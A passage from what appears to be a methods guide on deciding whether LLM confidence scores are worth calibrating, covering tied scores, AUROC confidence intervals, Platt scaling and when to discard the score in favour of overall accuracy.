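An analyst can check in a few steps whether calibration is worth doing. The first two steps need only a few hundred unlabeled scores from the intended prompt.

1. Count the distinct values, after checking that the model really wrote them. If there is only one, as with GPT-4o-mini on the support tickets, no threshold can separate any answers.
2. Measure the largest tie and compare it with the planned decision. In B, 80% of the answers share the top score. This doesn't interfere with reviewing the lowest 20%, but it rules out automating only the best 40%. Unlike Cacioli's validity screen with its cut at 50%, this step uses the threshold the operator actually needs.
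3. Label a sample and estimate AUROC with a confidence interval. For a useless score without ties, the standard error is √((n + 1)/(12·n₊·n₋)), where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers and n is their sum. With 200 answers, 60 of them wrong, a 95% interval extends about 0.09 either side, so an AUROC of 0.56 could easily be chance. With 1,000 answers and 300 errors, it extends about 0.04.
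4. Decide what to do with the score.

When a model is usually right, the reliability of an AUROC estimate depends more on the number of errors than on the sample size. The model was 99% accurate on 100 clean food photographs, so it made only one error. The AUROC of 0.92 for token probability reflects where that error ranked. The published interval of 0.86 to 0.97 comes from resampling the same answers, so it cannot show where a second error would have ranked.

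If AUROC is clearly above 0.5 and tied scores still allow the necessary thresholds, the analyst should calibrate for any decision that needs probabilities. Platt scaling of the log-odds is a sensible default, and a table of observed accuracies is enough if the model uses only a few confidence values. Raw scores are enough for a fixed review quota. In either case, the operator should keep labelling a small random sample and refit the calibration map when the source of the questions changes.

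If the score ranks poorly or one tie covers the important threshold, it is better to elicit confidence differently and repeat the check. For the setting in which GPT-4o-mini always stated 100% confidence, Gupta found that agreement among the eight combinations of model and prompt had an AUROC of 0.593. The improvement was modest and required running all eight combinations for every ticket.

If no practical signal does better, the analyst should discard the score and decide from the model's overall accuracy. At 70% accuracy, the system should answer every question if an error is less than 3.3 times as bad as a deferral, and otherwise defer them all.
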